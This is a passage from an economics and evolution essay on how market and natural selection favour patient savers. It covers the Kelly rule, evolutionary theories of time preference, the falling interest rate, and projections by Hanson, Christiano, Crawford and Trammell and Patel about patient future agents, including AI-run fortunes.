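That model uses replicator dynamics, in which a type spreads faster the better it does compared with the average. Blume and Easley had already objected to modelling markets this way. They argued that the approach might describe people who copy successful neighbours, but only under special assumptions about what the neighbours can observe, and they suspected that economists used it mainly because game theorists did. The objection matters here because copying is closer to persuasion than to selection.

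### How much risk to take

In the bounded economy with complete markets, attitudes to risk made no difference to survival. They matter a great deal when someone can bet repeatedly at fixed odds and their wealth can grow without limit. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average wealth, but only because a very small share of bettors win enormous sums. The chance of having any money left after ten tosses is 0.6%.

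The rule that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run is the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. It tells the bettor to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. For an even-money bet this means staking the difference between the probabilities of winning and losing, which is 20% of her wealth for this coin. Her growth per toss is then

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020,

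or about 2%. If she stakes half her wealth instead, she still gains 10% per toss on average across all possible outcomes, but over many tosses her fortune almost certainly shrinks by about 3% per toss. The few outcomes with long winning streaks pull up the average.

Someone with a curvature of 1 follows the Kelly rule just by doing what she prefers. Someone with a curvature of 2 stakes only about 10%, and her wealth grows by 1.5% per toss, half a point less than the Kelly bettor's. That gap is as large as the one between the Hardings and the Lowes in the original example, but it doesn't come from a difference in patience. The more cautious bettor prefers a smaller, safer fortune, so her choice isn't a mistake.

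In asset markets, the odds depend on what everyone else does. Blume and Easley's 1992 result allows investors to follow any rule for saving and investing, sensible or not. If one investor's rule gives her share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, she eventually holds all the wealth. An investor achieves that growth rate if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings according to the true probabilities.

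A person with accurate beliefs, a curvature of 1 and a high enough discount factor would choose to behave this way. But someone who did the same out of habit, or because a relative's will required it, would do equally well. Blume and Easley compare this with biology, where natural selection acts on genes only through an organism's visible characteristics. In markets, selection acts on how people save and invest, and on their values only as far as those affect this behaviour. Perfectly rational people can lose to people whose behaviour no sensible preferences would explain.

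### Selection beyond temporal neutrality

The growth rule gives no reason for selection to stop at temporal neutrality, though people who expect the patient to inherit the future often picture that as the end point. A discount rate can be negative, meaning that a person gives later benefits more weight than equal benefits now. Saving the best part of a meal for last may be a small example, and a founder who cares more about her great-grandchildren's comfort than her own would be a larger one.

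Suppose four agents each start with $1 million and earn a risk-free return of 5%, compounded continuously. Three have a utility curvature (γ) of 2. Their wealth grows at (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the return and ρ is the agent's discount rate, and they consume the rest of the return. The fourth is a pure accumulator, which reinvests its entire return regardless of what it values.

| Agent | Yearly growth of wealth | Share of wealth consumed each year | Wealth after 200 years |
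|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% | $20 million |
| Temporally neutral (0%) | 2.5% | 2.5% | $148 million |
| Discount rate of −2% | 3.5% | 1.5% | $1.1 billion |
| Pure accumulator | 5% | 0% | $22 billion |

Each percentage point cut from the discount rate adds half a percentage point of growth, whether the rate is positive or negative. The neutral agent outgrows the impatient one by the same margin as the agent with a negative rate outgrows the neutral one. At a discount rate of −5%, the agent would consume nothing and behave just like the accumulator.

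After two centuries, the pure accumulator is about 148 times richer than the neutral agent. Even if it started with only 1% of their combined wealth, it would catch up in about 184 years. At the end of the two centuries, the neutral agent would be spending $3.7 million a year. Consuming as little as the accumulator does may or may not be a loss, but it is no disadvantage in the competition for wealth.

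Very different agents can accumulate wealth in this way. One might be a trust whose founder forbade it to pay anything out. Another might be saving for an enormous project in the distant future and care about nothing before then. A third might love being rich, as the households in Suen's model do to a milder degree, since they value wealth for itself. This third agent could be extremely impatient, because owning the money gives it what it wants today. None of the three cares equally about all times, so we can't infer that trait from their success.

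Firms provide a partial parallel. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which some firms maximise the expected discounted value of dividends to their owners. Those firms almost surely fail within a finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely. After long enough, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profits. Serving the owners best is therefore a different aim from staying in business, even when the owners' interests include the future.

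A real family cannot be a pure accumulator because it has living expenses, but a rich one can come close. A family with $10 billion that lives on $1 million a year consumes 0.01% of its wealth each year. An organisation might need to spend heavily on repairs, security or research, but this counts as investment to the extent that it protects or increases its later wealth. Spending slows an agent's accumulation when it goes to things the agent wants for their own sake.

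The accumulator's lead depends on returns staying positive and on it continuing to save. If its own saving drove the return on capital to zero, reinvesting everything would no longer make it richer. A trust saving for a project in 2500 will spend its money then, and after that the largest fortunes will belong to agents that are still saving.

### The postponement paradox

An agent may keep waiting even though it cares about consumption and has no bias towards the future. A temporally neutral agent with a curvature of 1 can do this. It values a year's consumption as the logarithm of the amount consumed, and it wants the largest possible total value over an endless future.

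Suppose an agent earns 5% and spends 2% of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by 3%. Cutting its spending to 1% would raise growth to 4%. At first it would consume half as much as before, but its consumption would grow by an extra percentage point every year, so it would catch up with the original plan after about 69 years and stay ahead forever. After about 139 years, the accumulated gains would have made up for the earlier losses. A neutral agent must therefore prefer the new plan.

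By the same reasoning, spending 0.5% is better than spending 1%, 0.25% is better than 0.5%, and so on. Each cut takes longer to pay off, but an agent that gives equal weight to all times does not mind the wait. Yet spending nothing, which is the limit of this sequence, is the worst plan of all because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The agent therefore has no best plan. Sukhamoy Chakravarty and Tjalling Koopmans both examined this problem in the 1960s, when economists were trying to work out how much a country should save if it gave every generation equal weight.

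With a curvature of 2, the paradox disappears because extra consumption loses its value so quickly that the benefits of waiting are limited. If the agent earns a return r and spends a fraction s of its wealth each year, its total shortfall from the greatest possible satisfaction is proportional to 1 ÷ [s(r − s)]. The shortfall is smallest when s is half of r, which gives the neutral agent's 2.5% in the table. Cutting spending to 1.25% would make the shortfall a third larger.

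A small chance of extinction also restores a best plan, but that plan may involve little spending. If the neutral agent with a curvature of 1 faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, it should save as if its discount rate were 0.1% and spend 0.1% of its wealth a year. At a return of 5%, its wealth grows by 4.9% a year while it survives, almost as fast as the pure accumulator's. The neutral agent with a curvature of 2 has the same view about time but falls behind both.

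## Checking whether patience is passed on from one generation to the next

The Hardings' advantage builds up over centuries only if each generation is as patient as the last. Patient people might also come to make up more of the population through reproduction, regardless of who holds the wealth. Both outcomes depend on how closely children resemble their parents in patience and on how many children patient people have.

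Humans have already been through a very long competition of this kind, yet most still prefer rewards sooner rather than later. Many evolutionary models have trouble explaining this. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) describes the problem as evolution favouring patience, even over intelligence. The first question is therefore why biology might have left people impatient.

### Why waiting can cost descendants

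Consider an animal that can use its food to have young now or save some of it to have young next year. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, show that the type whose numbers grow fastest weights next year's offspring by the factor

p/λ,

where p is the parent's chance of surviving the year and λ is the factor by which the population grows. With 98% survival and 1% growth, this is 0.98/1.01, or about 0.97, which means a discount rate of roughly 3%. For small rates, the discount rate is simply mortality plus population growth. Mortality matters because the parent may die before next year's young arrive. Growth matters because young born now can start reproducing earlier.

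The animal doesn't need to know any of these odds. Evolution can simply give it a dislike of waiting, and then a response to risk has become pure time preference. (Whether such an origin discredits the preference is a separate question.)

Average population growth over the 1.8 million years of human evolution must have been very close to zero, which leaves mortality as the reason for impatience. Robson and colleagues cite death rates among hunter-gatherers of about 1% a year for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds. Experiments find far more impatience than this. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the average discount rate was about 33% a year, though macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. Measured rates include other reasons for wanting money early, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it was large enough that biologists and economists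 looked for another source of impatience.

### Half a parent's genes

The best-known candidate is sexual reproduction. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked what return a mother would need before giving something up for her daughter. He used kin selection theory, according to which a gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the chance that she carries the same gene, exceeds the helper's loss.

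1. A mother gives up a small part of her own chance of survival so that her daughter's chance will be better one generation later, when the daughter has reached the age the mother is now.
2. At the same age, the two can expect the same number of future children, so saving either life is worth equally many births.
3. The daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying the mother's gene for saving. The gene therefore gains nothing unless the daughter's benefit is at least twice the mother's cost.
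4. If the population grows at a yearly rate n, later births make up a smaller share of it, and the required benefit rises further, by the factor e^(nT) over a generation of T years.

A yearly return of r meets this requirement when e^(rT) = 2e^(nT), which gives

r = (ln 2)/T + n.

Rogers used a generation length of 28.9 years, based on Taiwanese records from 1906, and assumed no population growth. This gives a yearly rate of 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4%. The rate is the same for more distant descendants, because a grandchild carries a quarter of the genes and arrives after two generations. Rogers thought the figure agreed reasonably well with actual long-term interest rates.

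### Ageing instead of kinship

Relatedness explains less of Rogers's own results than the formula suggests. When a woman saves for herself, the person who benefits carries all her genes, so relatedness doesn't halve the benefit's value. Yet he calculates that a 20-year-old woman should discount a survival benefit by nearly half over twenty years. The annual rate is 5.9% for the first five years and 5.0% for the next five, then only 1.2% and 0.7% for the following two five-year periods.

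Most of the early discounting comes from ageing. A woman has fewer childbearing years left at 40 than when she was younger, so the same improvement in her chance of survival leads to fewer additional births. Kinship becomes the main cause only at long delays, when her descendants are the likely beneficiaries and the discount rate settles at about 2%. The death rate hardly affects these figures. Rogers tried life expectancies of 20 and 80 years and got similar curves, because a population with many deaths must also have many births if it isn't shrinking.

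The 2% figure is also doubtful. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers with the same title, point out that mothers have children at different ages. A 20-year-old saving for her newborn's twentieth birthday would need 3.5% a year to double her gift, while a 30-year-old saving for her newborn's thirtieth would need only 2.3%. If the market pays 3%, the first should save nothing for this purpose, and the second should keep saving past the point where she and her daughter are equally well off. Rogers's formula describes the case where they are equally well off. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers save for their children, but the transfer Rogers considers is zero. They add that he ignores the chance that the daughter dies first, and that he values all children of the same age equally, although those who inherit more are more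 likely to survive.

Robson and colleagues go further and argue that sexual reproduction may make adults more patient. In their model, parents divide each year's food between their own survival and their newborn children. Because a child inherits only half of a parent's genes, feeding a newborn is worth half as much to the parent. This applies equally this year and next, so it doesn't directly change how the parent weighs food now against food later. But it leads parents to keep more food for themselves, so they live longer, and their lower mortality gives them less reason to prefer food now.

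Young adults in this model are impatient because they expect to produce more food as they get older, so food is worth more to them now. Old adults expect to produce less, so they are more patient than their death rate would suggest. This is the effect of growth and curvature in the Ramsey equation, so it isn't evidence of pure time preference. Chu, Chien and Lee (2010), in *The evolutionary theory of time preferences and intergenerational transfers*, also let an organism divide its energy among growth, survival, reproduction and gifts to its young. They too find that time preference depends on age, with different patterns before and after maturity.

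Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that mortality plus population growth is the right discount rate only when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's. Shared risks to survival, such as disasters that strike everyone at once, push the rate higher and so add to impatience.

Suppose ordinary deaths take 2% of people a year, and a plague kills 90% of everyone once a century on average. The plague adds only 0.9 points to the average yearly death rate, but it lowers long-run growth by 2.3 points, because the survivors have to multiply tenfold to recover. If the population grows by 2.3% in plague-free years, it doesn't grow at all in the long run. The discount rate is then 4.3%, which is plague-free growth plus ordinary deaths. The sum leaves out plague deaths because the plague is as likely to kill a woman who postpones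 having a child as it is to kill a child she has already had, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. Adding average mortality to average growth would give 2.9%, which is too low.

### When every generation counts equally

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, reached a very different result four years before Rogers. They studied selection in an environment that can support only a limited number of people. The people who prevail save at the level that sustains the largest population, and act as if they were maximising the sum of well-being per person over all generations, without giving later generations less weight.

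A generation that leaves its children few tools and little cleared land leaves them poor. If every generation saves too much, most of what it produces goes into maintaining the tools. Consumption per person is highest at a level of saving in between, which economists call the golden rule. In a population of constant size, saving is at that level when one more tool would produce just enough to cover its own upkeep, so the return on capital after upkeep is zero.

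Rogers traces the disagreement to one assumption. If k is the share of genes that a child has in common with the parent who saves, his formula becomes

r = −(ln k)/T + n.

Human parents have a k of one half, which gives 2.4% plus population growth. Hansson and Stuart treat parent and child as genetically identical, so k is 1, its logarithm is zero, and only population growth remains. Rogers calls this assumption unrealistic, and it is for human genes. The assumption could be closer to the truth for an outlook that children learn from both parents, and it would hold exactly for anything that reproduces by copying itself.

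Biology therefore gives some support to neutrality between generations, but selection for descendants differs from selection for wealth. The pure accumulator, which outgrew everyone in the competition for wealth, would do badly in Hansson and Stuart's model because a lineage that consumed nothing could not feed any children. Saving beyond the golden rule lowers the number of people a lineage can support, so selection works against it.

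Actual saving doesn't fit the prediction very well. Collins (2013) notes in *Natural selection and saving* that developed Western countries save far less than the golden rule recommends, though some Asian countries come closer. Hansson and Stuart also expected harsh environments to favour people who like to work and save. They suggested this might explain why regions with hard winters were the first to escape subsistence living.

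The outcome may also depend on whether selection acts on individuals or on groups. In *A biological theory of social discounting*, Robson and Szentes (2014) assume that competition between individuals shapes private saving and competition between groups shapes public saving. In their model, private capital has to earn at least two or three percentage points more than public capital. The same people could then be fairly impatient with their own money and more patient when they decide together.

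### Patient families and the falling interest rate

Some economists think selection for patience has occurred in recorded history. The average real interest rate around the world fell from 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today, and the return on English land fell from about 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024) attributes the decline to patient families having more children.

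Under the Ramsey equation with a utility curvature of 1, the interest rate equals the discount rate plus the rate of economic growth. Incomes hardly grew before 1800, so a medieval interest rate of 11% implies a discount rate of about 11%. Growth has been faster since then, which would have raised interest rates if the discount rate had stayed the same. Interest rates fell instead, so the discount rate must have fallen by even more than interest rates did.

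In the model, families divide their income between consumption, raising children and buying land. Parents care about their children's future well-being, so having children is one way to provide for the future, and patient families have more of them. Children inherit their parents' discount rate exactly. The equations imply that the size of one family line relative to another grows by the ratio of their discount factors. A line with a yearly factor of 0.98 therefore gains about 2% a year on one with 0.96. This is the same advantage the patient saver had earlier, but it now applies to people as well as wealth.

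Stefanski and Trew take the present spread of patience from the Global Preference Survey, which measured preferences in many countries, and use their model to work back to the medieval spread. They didn't fit the model to the fall in interest rates, so matching it is a modest test. To isolate selection, they compare the full model with one that has a single family line, in which selection cannot occur. Selection explains most of the fall, and this still holds when they match the history of population, incomes and life expectancy. They make a stronger claim in the published version, where they call selection alone the key to the decline.

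The Price equation from the first section gives a rough idea of how strong the selection would have to be. In this model, a family line with a discount rate one point higher grows one point more slowly, so the average discount rate falls each year by the variance of discount rates across the population. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average falls by one point per century. For it to fall from 11.5% to 1% over seven centuries, or 1.5 points per century, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.2 points. That is quite small, but a line one standard deviation more patient than average would have to leave about 44% more surviving descendants than an average one in every thirty-year generation, for more than twenty generations.

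The surveys show a link in the right direction, which is easier to establish than a link of that size. In Bangladesh, more patient fathers have more children. In a large German survey, Stefanski and Trew found that people who rated themselves as more patient on a scale from 0 to 10 had more children, after controlling for age, income and other factors. Patience might make people want children, but raising children might also make people more patient, or at least make them describe themselves that way. A correlation in modern Germany is also weak evidence about medieval families, who had less control over births and lost many more children. The model can allow for part of this difference, because it works equally well if patient parents just keep more of their children alive.

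Longer lives are an obvious rival explanation, since people who expect to live longer have more reason to save. But life expectancy in England was roughly flat until the nineteenth century, by which time much of the fall in interest rates had already happened. Consumption also rose too late to explain the fall. Stefanski and Trew also examined changes in risk and in attitudes to risk, and concluded that neither could account for the pattern. Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti have argued that parents in some social classes deliberately teach their children patience. This works within two or three generations, and would belong to the second term of the Price equation, not to selection.

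The historian Gregory Clark, working with Gillian Hamilton, found that richer English families around 1600 had more surviving children, which Clark explains by the effect of wealth on survival. Stefanski and Trew reply that patience is the deeper cause because it produces the wealth. The two accounts predict similar family trees, so they are hard to tell apart using records of wealth and births. Interest rates could even fall without any difference in births, because in Becker's model saving by the most patient households is enough to lower them.

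### Individual death and extinction

If a family cares about its descendants, the risk of one member's death is a weaker reason to discount the future than it first seems, because that person's children can still enjoy the savings. Growiec and Prettner compare this risk with the risk of human extinction, which would leave no heirs. They consider several points of view and assume no other reason for discounting.

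With a 2% yearly chance of individual death, a 0.1% chance of extinction and a constant population size, their formulas give the following rates. The last row is for the case where a birth preserves half as much of a genetic line as a death removes.

| Whose future counts | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|
| A person who cares only about herself | 2.1% |
| A family that counts all its members equally | 0.1% |
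| A genetic line | 1.1% |

The selfish person treats the risks of death and extinction alike, since either would end her life. For the family, births make up for deaths, so only extinction matters. For the genetic line, Growiec and Prettner argue that births offset deaths only in part, because each child carries half of a parent's genes. They seem to count the loss twice. In a population of constant size, people have two children on average, and two half-shares make up for the loss of one parent's genes. Rogers's halving is different because it concerns a gift to one particular child. If Growiec and Prettner do count the loss twice, the last row should also be close to 0.1%.

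The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They make an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk, since these also lower the discount rate. This exception is large, because preventive measures are meant to lower the risk.

Selection doesn't preserve the caution that extinction risk justifies. Extinction would end every family line at once, so, like the plague in the earlier example, it gives none of them an advantage. A family that ignored the 0.1% risk would save slightly more than an equally patient family that allowed for it, and would be richer in any future where people survive.

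### The conditions for lasting selection

All these mechanisms require children to resemble their parents, and marriage weakens that resemblance. Suppose every Harding and every Lowe marries someone with an average discount rate of 1.5%, and their children's rates are halfway between those of their parents. The difference between the two families' discount rates then halves every generation. The Hardings' wealth at first grows half a point faster each year, but their lead never exceeds about 35%, whereas with perfect inheritance they were twelve times as rich after five centuries. The lead lasts longer if patient people marry each other. A trust with fixed rules avoids the problem because its rules stay the same across generations.

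Stefanski and Trew cite studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families in which patience persists between generations, whether through genes, imitation or teaching. Any of these would be enough for selection, but its speed depends on how closely children resemble their parents. If children inherit only half of their parents' difference from the average, the average discount rate falls half as fast. If they inherit none of that difference, as in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, the rate doesn't fall at all.

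For patience to spread through the population, people who save more must also leave more surviving children. This may no longer happen in rich countries, where most people consume far more than reproduction requires, as Collins observes in *Consumption and fitness*. Suppose patient couples have 1.8 children on average and impatient couples 2.2. After ten generations, the ratio of patient to impatient people would have fallen by 87%. Each patient heir could still be very rich, because fewer heirs would share each fortune, so patient people could own most of the wealth while becoming a small minority.

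For selection to favor patience, savings must also be safe. Collins points out that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume that savers can protect their property and leave it to their children. Where raiders or rulers often seize stores of grain, a family that eats its harvest may leave more descendants than one that saves it. In Stefanski and Trew's model, it takes millennia before only the most patient family line matters, and few systems of property have lasted that long.

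## Projecting the result to future agents

Several writers have applied these results to a future in which the competitors are copied minds, organisations or fortunes run by software. Some of the obstacles would then disappear, because a mind that copies itself can pass on its patience undiluted by a spouse's, and a trust run by a program has no heir who could squander it. But the projections also depend on premises that economists never had to defend in their models.

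### Very patient copies

The economist Robin Hanson posted an early version on a mailing list. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, asked whether our descendants will want what we want, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Competition will shape our descendants' values.
2. Among agents that reproduce by copying themselves, competition favours investors with accurate beliefs, a curvature of 1 and the lowest discount rate. Hanson took this from Blume and Easley's 1992 paper.
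3. Sexual reproduction works against such patience, because it leads parents to discount by about half per generation.
4. Sex is also a way of exchanging information about good designs. As other ways of exchanging it improve, copying should win.

He concluded that the future may belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians." (Hanson credits the halving to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result.)

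Peter McCluskey objected that DNA has always been able to reproduce without sex, and that sex won because it produces better-adapted organisms. Hanson answered that two things have changed. Organisms used to have little to invest in besides children, so asexual lines did not benefit from their patience. And uploads (human minds running on computers) and AI systems might be able to buy and sell designs for their own components, which would replace one function of sex. But a mind that keeps buying new components may not retain its values.

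Hanson considered such losses in another reply. A belief or habit that spreads from person to person might have only a 10% chance of surviving in the host who benefits from today's sacrifice, whereas a gene has a 50% chance of being passed to each child. Rogers's formula turns a 10% chance into a discount rate of about 8% a year, compared with 2.4% for genes. Even small errors matter when copying is frequent. A program that replaced itself every year, with a 1% chance each time that its successor had different aims, would have reason to discount by about 1% a year. The projection therefore depends as much on reliable copying as on the absence of sex.

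Hanson also noted that these agents would have little in common with the contented immortals of science fiction, because they would grow as fast as possible. This makes them very similar to the pure accumulator.

Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, repeated the forecast in a stronger form, expecting descendants "who do not discount future consumption." He relied on Blume and Easley's study of market selection, which supports a weaker claim. Among people with equally accurate beliefs, the market favours whoever has the highest discount factor, but that person could still discount the future, with a factor of 0.98 for example, if nobody is more patient. According to the abstract that Hanson quoted, the result may also fail in incomplete markets.

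### Why long views have not won already

If competition rewards patience, some institutions should have become very patient by now. In his Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why so few have. His strongest evidence that few have is that investments have long returned more than the economy's growth rate. Suppose investments return 5% a year and everyone else's wealth grows by 2%. A church that began with a millionth of the world's wealth and reinvested everything would have as much wealth as the rest of the world combined in about 480 years, if its own saving didn't drive the return down. Many churches are older than that, but none has come close to that much wealth.

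Hanson adds that very large, slow projects usually cost more than they are worth, and that people who build fortunes seldom pass the habit on to their grandchildren. The clearest exception is the effort religions and ideologies put into teaching the young and winning converts.

Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control culture and set its discount rate. People may be so bad at long-term planning that cultures learned not to trust them with distant plans, or with hoards that someone could steal. Or cultures may learn slowly, and have found ways to promote long-run outcomes in a few areas but no general method. Hanson leans towards this third explanation. If either of the last two is right, lowering people's discount rates would achieve little by itself, because an institution that values outcomes in the year 3000 gains nothing until it can make plans that work.

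Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Coming* predicts that the methods will eventually appear. If competition lasts long enough, some organisations or other "units" will both care about the distant future and plan for it effectively, and they will come to dominate. Hanson gives no date. He welcomes the change, although he defended discounting in 2008. He thinks the worst thing about the present world may be its neglect of the long run, including its tolerance of avoidable risks to human survival. To hasten the change, he suggests using prediction markets, which reward accurate forecasts with money, and releasing some organisations from tight human control so that selection can favour the ones that plan best.

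Hanson admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people "gives me pause." But he argues that if ordinary people discount the future, a strict ban on such entities would mean neglecting it forever. His argument assumes that the future benefits from the attention of anyone who cares about it. He concedes that there may be fights over the future's direction.

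Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, gives another reason for doubt. Someone who plans only for the next 24 hours can skip work and make art, but someone who plans for the next decade has to keep a job and stay on good terms with people. Hanson infers that anyone who really cares about the distant future should think much more about rivals. If so, extremely long-sighted agents who compete with each other might have little room for anything else.

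### Christiano's case for a good future

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a much more hopeful argument on the same mechanism. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, can be reduced to three premises:

1. Each generation shapes the next, so the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it.
2. People's values about the distant future are mostly altruistic.
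3. If such values have most of the influence, the people who hold them will make the future good.

Christiano supports the first premise by arguing that patient investors accumulate wealth, that people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and that those who care about government a century from now will work for that instead of for victories today. This competition gives selfishness no special advantage, because an altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people and an egoist who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to gather resources first. But wishes about one's own near future would gradually lose influence.

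Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from distant goals. And people can extend their influence only through "very lossy copies", such as children, who form their own values, and foundations, whose aims drift towards those of the staff they can hire. Machines that pursued distant goals and passed their aims on intact would remove both obstacles.

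The second premise rests mostly on impressions, which Christiano says come largely from academics and intellectuals. To him, people seem to reason more generously about the far future than about next week, care about fairness, and dislike fixing values in haste. He expects a bargain among humanity's long-range values to produce a future perhaps 10 times worse than his own values would, but probably not 1,000 times worse, which is a modest loss by his standards. He also thinks altruists would create most of the value even with 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

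In the comments, a reader pointed out that the argument also requires people to build machines with stable values before much more evolution takes place, give them today's altruistic values, and make them efficient enough to survive against cruder rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, but he put the probability that people would handle it between 50% and 90%.

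### Patient people with other aims

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) tests the argument by dividing people into three groups. Aligned long-termists care strongly about the future and roughly share Christiano's values. Fanatics, such as religious extremists and ethnic supremacists, also care strongly about the future but want a very different one. Short-termists are everyone else.

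Crawford uses the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. Spreading can include winning converts, so the model mixes selection with persuasion. Suppose there are no fanatics, and aligned long-termists start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while short-termists spread at 1. After ten steps, the long-termists make up about 60% of the population, and their share goes on rising towards 100%.

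Crawford then adds fanatics, who start with 0.2% and spread at 1.8. His equation gives these shares:

| Step | Aligned long-termists | Fanatics | Short-termists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |

Aligned long-termists peak at just above 20% of the population shortly after the eighth step and then decline. By step 12, people who care strongly about the future make up 97% of the population, as one would expect from Christiano's first premise, but most of them are waiting for something Christiano would hate. The fanatics overtake the aligned group between the fifth and sixth steps, while the aligned group is still growing quickly, so altruists could easily mistake the early trend for success.

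The numbers are illustrative. Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than aligned long-termists, and just as implausible that aligned long-termists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. He also gives an example that favours Christiano. Ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5% of the population and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The aligned group starts with 5% and spreads steadily at 1.5. It eventually outnumbers the fanatics, although at every moment some fanatical group is spreading faster.

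A group's influence may also matter more than its number of followers. Aligned long-termists might reason better and cooperate more readily, but fanatics may be quicker to seize power and silence opponents. Crawford also questions Christiano's first premise. People who worry about the distant future know how badly a drastic step could go wrong, so they may hesitate, while a politician with short-term aims reshapes institutions that last for generations. Even with complete control, aligned long-termists could build AI systems that don't share their values, or give those systems values that the long-termists would later reject. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

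His model shows why the argument relies so heavily on the second premise. Patience helps any long-range project, so the outcome depends on which projects patient agents start with and which of those projects spread. The model doesn't show that patience leads to fanaticism.

### When capital no longer needs workers

The most detailed recent projection concerns wealth. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless redistribution or some disaster interrupts it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. Philip Trammell is an economist and Dwarkesh Patel a podcaster. Their argument has four premises:

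1. So far, capital has needed workers. When the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from spiralling.
2. Once AI and robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful, and nearly all income goes to its owners.
3. Some people will keep saving more than others, for whatever reason, and the rich may also earn higher returns.
4. The events that used to break up fortunes, such as wars and spendthrift heirs, will become rarer.

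They conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to people who start out richest, save the most, take about as much risk as the Kelly rule prescribes, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

Trammell and Patel illustrate the first premise with a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Capital has behaved like the water because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States. It might not hold for robots that can build and run more robots, because they would not need people to operate them.

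The starting point would already be very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the income Gini might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses an earlier essay's argument that equal access to AI investment advice would freeze relative wealth at this stage. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because people with equal advice may still save at different rates.

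An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. AI systems may be even easier to bind to a plan. Charitable foundations should also gain, especially those that spend slowly. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but this requirement would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

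In Becker's model, the return falls until the Lowes live on wages alone. If the return stays high instead, the Lowes keep getting richer but fall further behind the Hardings. At a steady 10% return, with a curvature of 2, the Lowes' $1 million would become about $44 million after a century, while the Hardings would have $71 million. The people most at risk are those who own nothing when the change comes, including the roughly 25% of Americans who have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might still be very high in absolute terms, but wages would no longer limit inequality.

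### Whether the returns and the owners would last

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital can grow so far ahead of wages. He points out that people keep adding capital only while an extra machine earns enough to cover both its loss of value and their impatience, which he puts at 3–5% a year. Rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete, so AI equipment might lose 30% of its value annually, and investors would then need a return of at least 33%. For labour's share of income to shrink to nothing while people still earn something, returns would have to stay above that level for ever, however much capital there was. If land or energy ran short, capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

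That is a good reason to doubt the endpoint, but selection would still favor patience. A temporally neutral investor would still need a 30% return to cover obsolescence, but she would keep saving after people who needed 33% had stopped. If returns eventually fell to 30%, the outcome would look more like Becker's model.

The rich might also lose interest in accumulating wealth. Trammell debated this with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, in a June 2026 interview with Patel. Imas argued that more wealth usually does little for people after a certain point, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. If demand for what capital produces ran out, returns would fall and the rich would consume more. Trammell replied that people differ in how soon they have enough. Those who want to explore the universe or spread a religion may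 never get there, so they would save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. Imas did not dispute that a few such people might be enough for this to happen. This process selects for people whose wants are hard to satisfy, which depends on the curvature of their utility functions as much as on their patience.

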